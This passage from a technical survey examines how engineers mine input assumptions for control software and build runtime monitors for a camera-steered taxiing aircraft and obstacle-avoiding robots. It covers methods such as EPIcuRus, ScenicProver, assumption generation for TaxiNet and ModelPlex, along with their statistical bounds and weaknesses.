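G[0,20] (rpm ≤ 4500)

Replacing G with F would change the meaning from "at every moment" to "at some moment". Each signal also has a robustness for each formula, which measures how far the signal is from violating it. Here the robustness is the smallest value of 4500 − rpm during the 20 seconds. It is 200 if the engine peaks at 4,300 rpm and −100 if the engine peaks at 4,600 rpm. A search program can use the robustness to check whether a new input has brought the engine closer to a violation.

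Let M be the model, *u* an input signal and M(*u*) the resulting output. An assumption φ_in is a formula about the inputs alone that satisfies the following for every *u*:

*u* ⊨ φ_in ⇒ M(*u*) ⊨ φ_out

Suppose a component only delays its input by one second, and its output must be positive from second 1 to second 100. Assuming that the input is positive from second 0 to second 99 guarantees this. It is also the weakest assumption that does, because every other input violates the requirement. The weakest assumption is harder to identify for a transmission.

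### Simulate, label, learn, search

Mohammadinejad and colleagues' program works as follows:

1. It draws random input signals from a range that the user specifies.
2. It runs the model on each signal and labels the signal good if the output meets the specification and bad if it doesn't.
3. It proposes a formula with blanks for the numbers, such as "*x* stays below *c* between times τ₁ and τ₂", starting with the shortest formulas.
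4. It fills the blanks with several sets of values and calculates each signal's robustness for each set. From 70% of the signals, it learns a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these robustness values that separates good signals from bad ones.
5. It converts the tree into a formula and measures how well the tree sorts the other 30%. If the accuracy is too low, it returns to step 3 and proposes the next formula.
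6. If the accuracy is high enough, it searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the formula but leads to a bad output. If it finds one, it adds this input to the bad signals and learns again. If it finds none within a fixed number of simulations, it returns the formula.

The conversion in step 5 is possible because a question about robustness is a condition on the signal. For example, if the robustness of "*x* stays below 10" is more than 2, then *x* stays below 8. An ordinary decision tree treats the value at each moment as a separate variable. The team tested such a tree on artificial data in which one signal copied another after a short or a long delay. The tree grew to 179 nodes and was right half the time, no better than guessing, although a single short formula separates the two groups.

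The team reported three case studies:

| Model | Specification | Learned condition on the input | Accuracy on test signals | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | output stays between −1 and 1 | whenever *u*₁ is negative, *u*₂ stays at 0 or above for 5 seconds | 100% | 6,084 s |
| Automatic transmission | engine at most 4,500 rpm, car at most 120 mph | throttle below 40.4281 between times 240 and 480 | 98% | 28.18 s |
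| Fuel control | mixture of air and fuel stays close to its ideal ratio | throttle angle below 61.167 from time 0 to 100 | 100% | 13.40 s |

The researchers had built the oscillator themselves, so they knew that its output becomes too large if *u*₂ falls below zero within 3 seconds of *u*₁ doing so. The program learned 5 seconds instead of 3, and the team suspects that this happened because no training signal had a gap of between 3 and 5 seconds. The counterexample search could not correct the error, because it looks only for bad inputs that the formula admits, not for good inputs that the formula excludes. A monitor using this formula would raise a false alarm whenever *u*₂ fell below zero 4 seconds after *u*₁ did.

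The transmission formula has the opposite problem. Its 98% accuracy on 300 test signals means about six errors. If any of them was a bad signal that satisfied the formula, the formula is not an assumption as defined above. The formula also does not restrict the throttle before time 240 or after time 480. Full throttle may be harmless at those times, or the 600 signals may not have included a case where it does harm. The fuel control result is more convincing because it agrees with the design. Above a certain throttle angle, the model switches to a "power mode" that allows a different mixture.

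All three conditions are easy to monitor because a program only has to compare a reading with a number and track the time. But the method does not provide any lead time. An alarm sounds when the throttle passes 40.4281, and the time left is however long the engine takes to reach 4,500 rpm.

A mined assumption is a hypothesis that fits a finite number of simulations. Step 6 ends when the search has used up its simulations, which can also happen when the search has missed a counterexample. The method therefore doesn't support the statement in Mohammadinejad and colleagues' conclusion that an input satisfying a mined assumption is "guaranteed" to produce an acceptable output.

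### Submitting the hypothesis to a model checker

*Mining Assumptions for Software Components using Machine Learning* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2020) presents EPIcuRus, a program that also runs tests and learns a decision tree, but adds the missing step of verifying the resulting condition. It does this with QVtrace, a commercial model checker for Simulink. If QVtrace can't confirm the condition, EPIcuRus runs more tests and learns a new one.

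The main example is the autopilot of a small aircraft, which must reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. It fails for some inputs because the pilot may give the engine too little power to climb. One branch of a decision tree required a throttle setting between 0.44 and 0.57 and a pitch wheel setting of at least 5. The lower throttle limit matches the need for power. The upper throttle limit and the pitch wheel limit may be unnecessary, in which case the assumption is stronger than it has to be.

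The researchers started with 92 specifications for 11 industrial models. QVtrace could not handle 27 of them because it didn't support the model or reached no verdict. Another 47 needed no assumption, since QVtrace proved that 46 hold for every input and refuted one. For each of the remaining 18, EPIcuRus found a confirmed assumption at least once in 50 runs. A single one-hour run succeeded for about 78% of them. Concentrating the tests near the boundary between passing and failing inputs helped, since the figure was 65% with more evenly spread random tests.

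QVtrace sometimes reports only that no violation occurs up to a certain time. EPIcuRus also accepts this as confirmation of an assumption, but the guarantee then holds only up to that time.

Decision trees in EPIcuRus are also limited because each question compares one input with one number, while some components need a condition on a combination of inputs, such as a weighted sum. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces the trees with genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and alters formulas and favours those that score best. A formula scores higher if fewer failing tests satisfy it. Once no failing test does, it scores higher the more tests satisfy it, which pushes the search towards weak assumptions.

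They tested three ways of generating formulas on 32 combinations of a specification and a type of input signal, with 100 one-hour runs for each combination:

| Method | Runs with a proved assumption | Combinations proved at least once | Share of random inputs admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming | 47.9% | 31 of 32 | about 50% |
| Decision trees | 46.7% | 26 of 32 | about 30% |
| Random formulas | 48.9% | 22 of 32 | about 42% |

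More than half of the runs with each method therefore ended without a proved assumption. Genetic programming did slightly worse than random formulas on this measure because it searches for the weakest assumption, which brings it close to the boundary of the safe inputs and sometimes slightly beyond it. For a controller of two water tanks, it produced the assumption that one input is at most 0.5855 or at least 2.0065. This is wrong, although "below 0.58 or at least 2" is correct. The failing inputs lie between 0.58 and 0.5855, a range only 0.0055 wide that a few hundred tests can easily miss.

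The hardest case was a component that controls the orientation of ESAIL, a small satellite that serves shipping. When the satellite already points the right way, the component must command almost no turning force about one axis. The researchers and the satellite's engineers worked out an assumption by hand, a ten-term formula that combines the satellite's rotation speeds with the momentum of the wheels that turn it. QVtrace could neither prove nor refute that this assumption is sufficient. EPIcuRus then produced 100 assumptions in 100 five-hour runs. Most of them included at least one of the two most important terms, but QVtrace could not prove any of them sufficient either.

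The researchers then restricted the search to simpler formulas, and 16 of 100 one-hour runs produced a proved assumption, or about one every six hours. These assumptions in effect require slow rotation about two axes, so they exclude many safe inputs. To get a proof, engineers therefore have to accept a stronger assumption than they could have without one. Unproved formulas cannot support a guarantee, even when they are close to the right one, but the satellite's engineers found them useful for spotting design errors, for example when a formula omitted an input that they expected to matter.

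To load the satellite component, the team also had to replace 19 blocks of custom code with blocks that QVtrace supports. They compared the old and new blocks on a set of generated inputs, so the evidence that the proved model matches the original comes from tests.

### Combining proofs and tests

When a model checker returns no verdict, engineers can use simulations to support a claim about probability. If they fix a condition, then draw *n* inputs at random and all *n* runs succeed, the probability of success is at least (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*) with confidence *c*. For 300 runs and 95% confidence, this bound is 99.0%. The claim holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution. Engineers can't reuse the signals from which the condition was learned, because the condition was fitted to them.

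In *ScenicProver*, Vin and colleagues combine such estimates with proofs by dividing a system into components and giving each one a contract, which consists of an assumption and a guarantee. The evidence for a contract can be a proof, a set of simulations or a statement that the engineers assume. Their program checks each proof with Lean, a proof assistant, and calculates what the contracts imply for the whole system.

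Their drone must stay more than 1 metre from a wall and the floor. In an eight-hour test of the whole drone, all 1,752 simulations succeeded. At 99.9% confidence, the formula above gives a bound of 0.001^(1/1752), the 99.61% mentioned in the first section. The team then proved that the drone is safe whenever satellite reception is good and the wind is below certain limits, assuming that the sensors and motors perform as rated. These conditions hold in 53% of the scenes. The program can recognise those scenes before simulating them, so it counts them as successes and simulates only the others. In eight hours it simulated 1,738 scenes without a failure and counted another 1,980 as proved. The bound rises to 99.81% only because the total number of successes is larger, at 3,718.

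The emergency braking system shows how the program combines different components. It measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle reading. If two readings are accurate to within 0.1 metres, the middle one must be too.

| Claim | Evidence | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| The radar and laser are accurate in their rated conditions | assumed | 100% |
| The filter returns the middle reading | proof | 100% |
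| The measured distance is accurate in all scenes | the two claims above, plus simulation | 95.59% |
| The controller brakes fully when the measured distance is too short | proof | 100% |
| The speedometer is exact | assumed | 100% |
| Full braking slows the car as expected | assumed | 99% |

Two claims have bounds below 100%, which allow failure probabilities of up to 4.41% and 1%. In the worst case, the two kinds of failure never happen in the same scene, so their probabilities add up to 5.41%, which gives the first section's bound of 94.59%. Each of the two bounds has a confidence of 99.9%, and multiplying these confidences gives 99.8% for the result. This multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, which Vin and colleagues assume.

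The proofs greatly reduced computing time. Within 15 minutes, the combined method gave a better bound for the braking system than eight hours of simulation without the sensor guarantees. Writing the Lean proofs for this system by hand took the team considerable time. For the drone, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. An error by the tool could not have produced a false guarantee, because *ScenicProver* generates the statements to be proved and Lean checks the proofs.

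The 95.59% bound for the distance averages over easy and difficult scenes. In the scenes outside the rated conditions, 197 of about 3,600 simulations failed, and the bound for these scenes alone is 93.34%. All these figures come from simulated sensors. In the braking study, the simulated camera's output is the true distance plus a small random error, whereas a real camera's errors depend on what is in the picture, as they do for the taxiing aircraft in the next section.

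## An aircraft that taxis by camera: finding the assumptions at verification

TaxiNet is an experimental system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the painted centreline. Boeing developed it for a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. A camera on the right wing photographs the ground ahead, and a neural network estimates how many metres the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline. One version also estimates the angle between the aircraft and the line. A controller steers by these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture.

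To verify this system in the usual way, engineers would need an environment model containing every picture the camera could take from every position. Nobody can describe all these pictures in equations, because they depend on the sun, the clouds, the rain, the state of the paint and much else. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) explains why the network is also an obstacle. The network has 24 layers and no specification, and a small change in a picture can change its estimate. Existing tools can prove statements about networks of modest size, but only for some of the possible pictures, and it was unclear how such statements would show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

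The tutorial *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Seshia, Torfah and colleagues, 2021) reports on about 4,000 runs in a flight simulator. The aircraft failed to track the centreline to within 1.5 metres in 45% of the runs and left the runway in 9%. One unexpected cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which led to errors by the network in the afternoon. Retraining the network on a better set of pictures reduced the two failure rates to 17% and 0.6%.

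### Proving safety without the network

Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid modelling the pictures by splitting the system in two. M₁ is the controller together with the movement of the aircraft, which engineers can model. M₂ is the camera together with the network, which they can't. The two parts exchange only the aircraft's true position, which determines the picture, and the network's estimate of it. The researchers then look for an assumption A about this exchange and use the following rule:

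⟨A, M₁, Φ⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ ⇒ ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, Φ⟩

⟨A, M₁, Φ⟩ means that any system that contains M₁ and satisfies A meets the specification Φ. "True" stands for no assumption, and ∥ means the two parts run together. So if M₁ is safe under A, and the camera and network always satisfy A, the whole system is safe.

A program can prove the first condition. For the reasons above, nobody can prove the second, so the researchers propose checking A with a monitor while the aircraft taxis. They want A to be the weakest assumption, the one that M₂ satisfies exactly when M₁ ∥ M₂ meets Φ. This assumption doesn't depend on any particular network, camera or weather.

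A simplified example shows how a program can compute it. Suppose that the taxiway has a left, a middle and a right strip, and that the aircraft starts in the middle. If the network's estimate is "left", the controller steers one strip to the right. If it is "right", the controller steers one strip to the left, and if it is "middle", the aircraft goes straight on. The program works as follows:

1. It builds a transition system, a diagram of the aircraft's possible states and the steps between them. Every way of leaving the taxiway leads to a single error state.
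2. It works backwards from the error state and also marks as errors all states from which the network can no longer prevent the violation. If the aircraft is in the left strip and the estimate is "right", the controller steers left and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Everything after the estimate happens automatically, so the program marks all of it. It stops at the estimate, because a different estimate would have kept the aircraft safe.
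3. It deletes every step that leads to an error. The sequences that remain are the assumption.

Here the assumption is that the network never estimates "right" when the aircraft is in the left strip, or "left" when it is in the right strip. The network can mistake one of the three strips for another in six ways, and the assumption rules out only these two. If the network mistakes the left strip for the middle, for example, the aircraft continues along the left strip.

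### Which mistakes matter

The model has three strips and three headings (straight, turned left and turned right). The outer strips begin 2.7 metres from the centreline, and an aircraft counts as turned if its heading is off by more than about 11.7 degrees. The aircraft violates the specification if it gets more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns by more than 35 degrees. The model checker found no violation when the estimates were perfect, so only wrong estimates can cause one.

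The network can give nine different estimates, and each leads to one of three commands. Păsăreanu and colleagues' program derives which estimates are acceptable in each true state. Its output for this model amounts to the following:

| True strip and heading | Commands that are safe | Acceptable estimates (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle, straight | any | 9 |
| Middle, turned left | straight on or right | 6 |
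| Middle, turned right | straight on or left | 6 |
| Left, straight | straight on or right | 6 |
| Left, turned left | right | 3 |
| Right, straight | straight on or left | 6 |
| Right, turned right | left | 3 |

These seven states have 56 possible wrong estimates, and 32 of them are harmless. The usual way to test a network would penalise all 56, because it counts every deviation from the true position as an error. Developers can test the network against the table one picture at a time, as long as they know where the aircraft was when the camera took it. If the network's estimates satisfied the table for every possible picture, the aircraft would be safe without a monitor. The study's industrial partner uses these conditions to work out what to require of the network.

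### A monitor that sees only estimates

A monitor can't use the table during operation because the aircraft's true position isn't available, which is why the aircraft needs a network to estimate it. The researchers therefore compute another assumption that mentions only the estimates. The program keeps track of every position the aircraft might be in, and forbids an estimate if it would be dangerous in any of them. Păsăreanu and colleagues show that an assumption never becomes weaker when it may refer to fewer quantities. Sometimes no assumption about the estimates alone is enough.

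In the example with three strips, if steering always moves the aircraft by exactly one strip, a monitor can track its position exactly by counting moves from the middle. If the ground is slippery, steering may sometimes have no effect. After the estimate "left", the aircraft steers right and may be in the middle or the right strip. If the next estimate is "right", it steers left and may be in any of the three. From then on, the monitor has to reject both "left" and "right", since each would be dangerous in one of the strips. If the aircraft is in the right strip and the network correctly reports this, the monitor raises a false alarm.

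The study's model of the aircraft has no slippery ground. Every command has exactly one effect, and the aircraft always starts in the middle, pointing straight ahead. The monitor can therefore work out the true position from the past estimates, and the sizes of the computed assumptions suggest that this is what it does:

| Strips | States in the model of controller and aircraft | States in the assumption | Time to compute |
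|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

With *n* strips and three headings, there are 3*n* combinations. The aircraft can't reach two of them. In this model it faces right only after moving right, so it can't face right in the leftmost strip, and for the same reason it can't face left in the rightmost strip. That leaves 3*n* − 2 combinations, which is the number of states in the assumption for every size the researchers tried.

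The small monitor is easy to run on an aircraft, but its guarantee depends heavily on the model of the aircraft's movement. Like the road divided into squares, that model isn't an over-approximation. In the model, an aircraft whose heading is off by 10 degrees stays in its strip as long as the controller steers straight on, but a real one would drift sideways about 17 centimetres for every metre it rolled. The researchers expect their method to extend to models with continuous movement. The effect of a command would then be less certain, so the monitor would have to be stricter, as on the slippery ground.

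### How often the monitor would stop the aircraft

To find out how restrictive the monitor is, Păsăreanu and colleagues ran two versions of the network, one more accurate than the other, on 11,108 pictures and counted the errors. They put the resulting probabilities into PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, and confirmed that in the model the aircraft with the monitor never violates the specification. They also used PRISM to calculate the probability of an alarm, which approaches 1 on long journeys for both versions but grows much more slowly for the more accurate one.

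The paper's appendix lists one set of these probabilities. When the aircraft is in the left strip, for instance, the network reports the correct strip only 32% of the time and otherwise reports the middle. In the three-strip model, these figures lead to an alarm within two estimates in about 8% of runs, and within ten estimates in about 49%. This calculation, like the PRISM model, treats the errors in successive pictures as independent, but a shadow would probably cause the same error in many pictures in a row.

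None of these alarms is false in the model, because each forbidden estimate would lead directly to a violation. On a real taxiway many of them might be false, since an aircraft doesn't cross a third of the taxiway with every steering command. The model also ends the run as soon as the monitor raises an alarm, so it doesn't cover what happens next, when an aircraft that may be close to the edge and pointing towards it has to stop. The alarm comes only one step before the violation would, which may not leave enough time.

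### Learning when not to trust the network

The monitor described so far detects a dangerous estimate but does not warn that conditions are bad. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in the paper accompanying the tutorial *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, wanted to predict trouble from conditions such as the weather and the time of day. This meant learning the network's operational design domain and having a monitor detect when the aircraft is about to leave it.

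Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, restates the definition that the group later used. Let σ be the observations so far and *d* the number of steps to look ahead. Then σ belongs to the operational design domain if every run of the system that produces σ meets the specification for the next *d* steps. If two runs produce the same σ and one of them violates the specification within those steps, σ lies outside the domain. A perfect monitor would therefore be as cautious as the one that tracks all possible positions. Finding it would require every possible run, so the researchers learned an approximation from simulations.

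They used VerifAI, an open-source toolkit for testing and analysing systems that contain machine learning. The procedure resembles the one for learning input conditions for control software, except that the conditions now describe the surroundings:

1. A program in Scenic describes the situations to simulate. The time is between 6 am and 6 pm, there are six types of cloud, and it rains a third of the time, but only with the three types of cloud that can bring rain. The aircraft starts up to 8 metres from the centreline, anywhere along 2,000 metres of runway, with its heading off by up to 30 degrees.
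2. VerifAI draws situations from this program and runs them in a flight simulator. The specification is that the aircraft gets to within 2.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stays there.
3. The engineers select the quantities that an aircraft could observe reliably during operation. Torfah and colleagues advise against using the camera's pictures or the network's estimates, because these are what the monitor is supposed to check.
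4. VerifAI cuts each run into short windows and labels each window by what happens afterwards. In this study, a window was good if the specification held in at least 8 of the 10 steps that began five steps later. Brief deviations therefore didn't count, and an alarm would come early enough for a response.
5. A learning program builds a decision tree that separates good windows from bad ones. The researchers adjusted the weights so that the tree would miss fewer dangerous situations, at the price of more false alarms.

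Identical windows can have different labels, for example because the simulator doesn't behave exactly the same way each time. Engineers can call all such windows bad, which gives a very cautious monitor, or they can average their labels. Methods that reproduce every label exactly work poorly on such data. They also work poorly with so many possible observations. There are 6,144 at each step, even with only 16 values for the time of day and 8 for the starting position.

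### Shadows and skid marks

The researchers first used 500 simulations to learn a monitor that relied only on the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position and heading. It raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, when the aircraft left the runway in most simulations. It raised far fewer on very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow. The learning program had no information about shadows, but the time and the clouds were enough to predict them.

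Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markers at 1,000 feet. Long black skid marks covered the centreline there, and none of the selected quantities related to them. The researchers added information about skid marks and had the monitor look back over ten steps. After ten steps on skid marks, the new monitor raised an alarm and switched to a safe controller, in this study a simple program that imitated a human pilot. The controller steered the aircraft back to the middle, and the monitor switched back to the network once the marks ended.

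A real aircraft would need a way to detect the marks without the camera. It could perhaps compare its satellite navigation position with a map of the runway, but the map would need regular updates because tyres keep leaving new marks.

### What the statistics guarantee

Such a monitor is guaranteed to be "probably approximately correct", meaning that with enough training data, the learned tree has a high probability of classifying new situations nearly as well as the best tree of its kind. The monitor can still be wrong in some runs, and there is a small chance that the training data were so unrepresentative that it is wrong in many. More data of the same kind won't help if even the best tree lacks the necessary information, as it did for the skid marks.

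Like the bounds from *ScenicProver*, the guarantee holds only for the distribution in the Scenic program, which here excludes night. The simulator also has to render shadows and wet concrete accurately enough that the network makes the same errors as it would on real images.

Torfah and colleagues don't report how often their two monitors missed a danger or raised a false alarm. A standard inequality can be used to estimate how many tests would be needed to measure these rates. If engineers try a finished monitor in *n* new, independent runs, the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²). At 95% confidence, 500 runs measure the error rate to within about 6 percentage points, and measuring it to within 1 point takes more than 18,000 runs. Splitting each run into many windows doesn't reduce the number of runs needed by much, because windows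 from the same run resemble each other.

Cluitmans tried the approach on cars, using a later version of the method that adds the monitor's mistakes to the training data and retrains the monitor. A car had to avoid a parked one and braked when the monitor raised an alarm. Cluitmans measured how often alarms occurred and how often the cars still collided, since a monitor that always raised an alarm would prevent collisions but be useless. In simple scenes, decision trees led to very few collisions and a stable rate of alarms. In more complex scenes, they fitted the training data too closely and raised far more alarms than there were collisions. Cluitmans concluded that such scenes need a different type of classifier, which would be somewhat less readable than a decision tree.

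### Missed dangers, false alarms and things nobody listed

Păsăreanu and colleagues' monitor can't miss a dangerous estimate if the model of the controller and the aircraft is right, whereas the learned monitor can miss dangers even if the simulator is perfect. Torfah and colleagues accept this because, they argue, a monitor that never misses a danger is usually so cautious that people start to ignore it. They think it's better to allow both false alarms and missed dangers, while giving more weight to missed dangers. That is reasonable when a pilot on board can also see the edge of the runway, but harder to defend when nobody is on board.

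Neither monitor avoids unnecessary alarms. A learned monitor that treats clear afternoons as risky will take over in some runs that would have gone well. The proved monitor responds only to a dangerous estimate, so a clear afternoon alone doesn't trigger it, but it becomes stricter as the aircraft's movement becomes less predictable. The learned monitor can raise the alarm earlier, several steps before the aircraft strays or even before it starts to move. An aircraft could carry both, using the learned monitor to decide when to use the network and the proved one as a last check.

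The proved monitor deals well with unknown variables on the camera's side. Its assumption concerns only the estimates, so it doesn't matter whether a bad one is caused by a shadow, a dirty lens or something nobody has thought of. But it has no protection against unknown influences on the aircraft's movement, such as ice or a flat tyre, because the proof relies on a model that leaves them out. The learned monitor could take ice into account if the simulator included it and the aircraft could measure it. It can't learn about anything missing from the simulator, and the skid marks show that it can also miss things the simulator includes.

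### Comparing pictures instead of naming causes

Another way to deal with unlisted variables is to check the pictures directly, without deciding which features matter. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does this with an image encoder, a trained network that turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures of similar scenes usually have embeddings that are close together. An engineer supplies reference pictures, and a basic condition in the paper's new temporal logic is that the current picture's embedding is within a threshold distance ε of the nearest reference embedding. Engineers can combine such conditions with "always", "eventually" and "until".

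In one example, the reference pictures show a robot's empty gripper, and the specification is that the gripper always stays empty. In four successive pictures the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The threshold is 0.409, so the monitor reports a violation at the fourth picture, where the gripper has grasped an object.

The result depends on the threshold, and Kapoor and colleagues describe a way to choose it that limits missed detections. They take *n* recorded runs in which they know when the condition holds, and note the largest distance at which it holds in each run. They set ε to the *k*-th smallest of these distances, where *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1) rounded up. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, ε is the 95th smallest. The monitor then has a probability of at least 95% of recognising the condition every time it holds in a new run of the same kind. As with the learned decision trees,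 this bound doesn't apply to a new kind of run.

The team tested the logic on a simulated car and on robot arms, but not on aircraft. For the car, the method for limiting missed detections raised the share of cases in which the monitor recognised that the car had reached its goal to 93%, from 83% with a threshold that balances both kinds of error. The share of the monitor's reports that were correct fell from 87% to 79%. On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor agreed with the true labels 94% of the time on average and got the order of the steps right in four of five recordings. A vision-language model agreed only 57% of the time, but it was a small model from 2024, so this is weak evidence about current models.

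On a runway, engineers could require every picture to resemble pictures from successful runs. Depending on the encoder, snow on the centreline might then raise an alarm even though nobody had listed snow as a variable. Kapoor and colleagues found that their monitor did worse when different situations had similar embeddings, and a shadow that shifts TaxiNet's estimate by several metres may hardly change the embedding. An unfamiliar picture may also be harmless, such as one with a new hangar in the background. Kapoor and colleagues add that people can't yet fully interpret these conditions. "Clear weather after noon" suggested to Torfah and colleagues that they look for a shadow, but a distance of 0.427 doesn't show what is wrong.

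## A robot that must stop before obstacles: monitors derived from a proof

Nothing on board the taxiing aircraft checks the model of its movement, so no alarm would sound if ice made the aircraft move differently from the model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) illustrates the problem with a bouncing ball. If engineers proved a model of the ball safe and then renamed the file "car", the proof would not make any car safer.

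Mitsch and Platzer's *ModelPlex* (2016), which extends their shorter 2014 paper, describes a way to check the model while the machine runs. A theorem prover first proves that the model is safe, then derives from it a formula that a monitor can evaluate on sensor readings.

### A proof that covers motion and control

A robot's software makes decisions in steps, while the robot itself moves continuously. Differential dynamic logic can describe both. In this logic, a short program α stands for one control cycle, in which the controller chooses a command and the robot then moves according to differential equations for at most ε seconds. α* stands for any number of cycles. The formula [α*]Φ means that Φ holds after every possible run, and ⟨α*⟩Φ means that Φ holds after at least one. A safety proof is a proof of

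*I* → [α*]Φ

where *I* describes the permitted starting states, such as a robot standing still.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved statements of this kind. If all obstacles are stationary, their robot may brake at any time, and it may stay where it is once it has stopped. It may accelerate only if its distance to every obstacle is more than

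*v*²/(2*B*) + (*A*/*B* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*)

Here *v* is the robot's speed, *B* its braking and *A* its acceleration. The term *v*²/(2*B*) is the distance the robot needs to stop from its current speed. The rest allows for the delay, since the robot may accelerate for a whole cycle before its next decision and then has to lose the extra speed. With *v* = 2 m/s, *B* = 2 m/s², *A* = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, braking takes 1 metre and the delay adds 0.31, so the robot needs 1.31 metres.

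The proof shows that after every cycle the robot is still more than *v*²/(2*B*) from the obstacle, which is enough room to stop. It holds for all positive values of *A*, *B* and ε, so engineers can use their own robot's values without redoing the proof.

### From the model to a formula

Let *x* be the previous readings and *x*⁺ the current ones. The monitor has to find out whether the model could have got from *x* to *x*⁺, which the logic expresses as ⟨α*⟩(*x* = *x*⁺). A robot's computer can't evaluate this quickly, since α* contains a loop, free choices and differential equations. The theorem prover therefore simplifies it before the robot is switched on:

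1. It replaces the loop with a single cycle.
2. It replaces each statement in the program with the condition that the statement imposes.
3. It solves the differential equations, which turns the motion into equations between old and new readings.
4. It eliminates any remaining "there is a value such that". The conditions that don't hold for all readings make up the monitor's formula.

For a robot driving straight at a wall, let *d* be the distance to the wall, *a* the commanded acceleration and *t* the time since the last check. The formula then amounts to four conditions:

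- *a* = −*B*, or the robot is standing still and *a* = 0, or *a* = *A* and *d* is more than the required distance
- *v*⁺ = *v* + *at*
- *d*⁺ = *d* − *vt* − *at*²/2
- 0 ≤ *t* ≤ ε and *v*⁺ ≥ 0

Mitsch and Platzer warn that writing such conditions by hand is error-prone. For example, an engineer might require *t* = 0 because the program resets its clock with *t* := 0 in each cycle, but the clock has been running since the reset. The theorem prover justifies each step of the derivation, so whenever the formula is true, the model could have made the same move. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to self-driving cars, describes this as finishing the proof at runtime with measured values.

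ModelPlex derives three monitors in this way:

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | at the start of each cycle | whether the model could have produced the change since the last readings |
| Controller monitor | before a command reaches the motors | whether the model's controller could have chosen this command |
| Prediction monitor | before a command reaches the motors | whether the robot will still have room to stop at the next check, even if its motion deviates from the model by up to a stated amount |

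If a check fails, the robot switches to its fallback, full braking. The controller does not have to be proved safe and can be a neural network, because the monitors check only its commands and their effects.

### A wet floor

Suppose the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s² instead of 2. It is driving at 2 m/s, 1.31 metres from a wall, and its controller commands one more cycle of acceleration. The controller monitor accepts this command because its formula still contains *B* = 2.

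After a tenth of a second, the robot is moving at 2.1 m/s and starts to brake. The model monitor has raised no alarm so far because the robot accelerated normally. After another tenth of a second, the speed should be 1.9 m/s, but the sensors measure 2.0 m/s. The condition *v*⁺ = *v* + *at* fails, so the monitor reports that the motion no longer fits the model.

By now the robot is 0.9 metres from the wall and needs 2 metres to stop. The fallback is to brake, which the robot is already doing. It hits the wall half a second later at about 1.5 m/s.

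The same alarm would have prevented the collision if the robot had braked earlier, perhaps to test its brakes. If it brakes for one cycle at 2.5 metres from the wall, the alarm comes with 2.3 metres left. The robot is then moving at 1.9 m/s and needs 1.8 metres to stop on the wet floor. A simpler monitor that only compared the distance with *v*²/(2*B*) would raise no alarm at this point, because with *B* = 2 the calculated stopping distance is only 0.9 metres.

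The prediction monitor offers limited help if the floor stays wet. If engineers allow the acceleration to deviate by up to 1 m/s², the robot needs 1.42 metres before it may accelerate. But this calculation allows for the deviation only until the next check, and assumes that the brakes work as modelled after that. If the floor stays wet, the robot needs 2.41 metres, the distance for *B* = 1. Mitsch and colleagues point out that engineers can set *B* to the weakest braking in the robot's specification or to what the current terrain allows. The second option lets the robot drive closer to walls on a dry floor, but the robot then needs a way to recognise a wet one.

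### What a satisfied monitor proves

By the main theorem in *ModelPlex*, the machine currently meets its specification if the model has a safety proof, the machine started in a state that satisfies *I*, and every pair of successive readings so far has satisfied the model monitor. Under these conditions, the robot also has room to stop. The theorem does not cover the next cycle. For the guarantee to extend that far, the command must pass the controller monitor, and the motion must either keep following the model or stay within the bound that the prediction monitor uses. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible between readings if the real machine can deviate from the model without limit.

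The theorem also assumes that the sensor readings are the true state. If a distance sensor always read half a metre too much, the measured distance would still shrink at the right rate, so the robot would pass every check in the formula and drive into the wall without triggering a monitor.

The checks must also run on time. If the computer hangs for 0.3 seconds, the condition *t* ≤ ε fails and the monitor reports it, but by then the robot may have travelled another 0.6 metres.

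Whether the fallback works depends on what went wrong. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves that the fallback keeps the machine safe after a bad command, because it can replace the command before the motors act on it. The paper's theorem about bad motion is weaker. It shows that the machine would have stayed safe if the fallback had started at the beginning of the cycle in which the motion went wrong, but the monitor detects the problem only at the end of that cycle. The theorem also assumes that the machine follows the model once the fallback is active. Neither condition holds on the wet floor, since the robot was already braking and its brakes were the problem.

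### Readings that are slightly wrong

Sensors and motors are never exact, so a monitor that required readings to match the model exactly would raise alarms all the time. Engineers can include the expected errors in the model. A measured value may then differ from the true value by up to a stated amount, and the effect of a command may differ from the intended effect in the same way, for example because a wheel slips. The monitor checks whether some true state within these limits could explain the readings. The safety proof must cover the same limits, so the controller must leave a larger safety margin. In Mitsch and Platzer's main example, a water tank, the controller must assume that the water is above the measured level by the sensor's maximum error.

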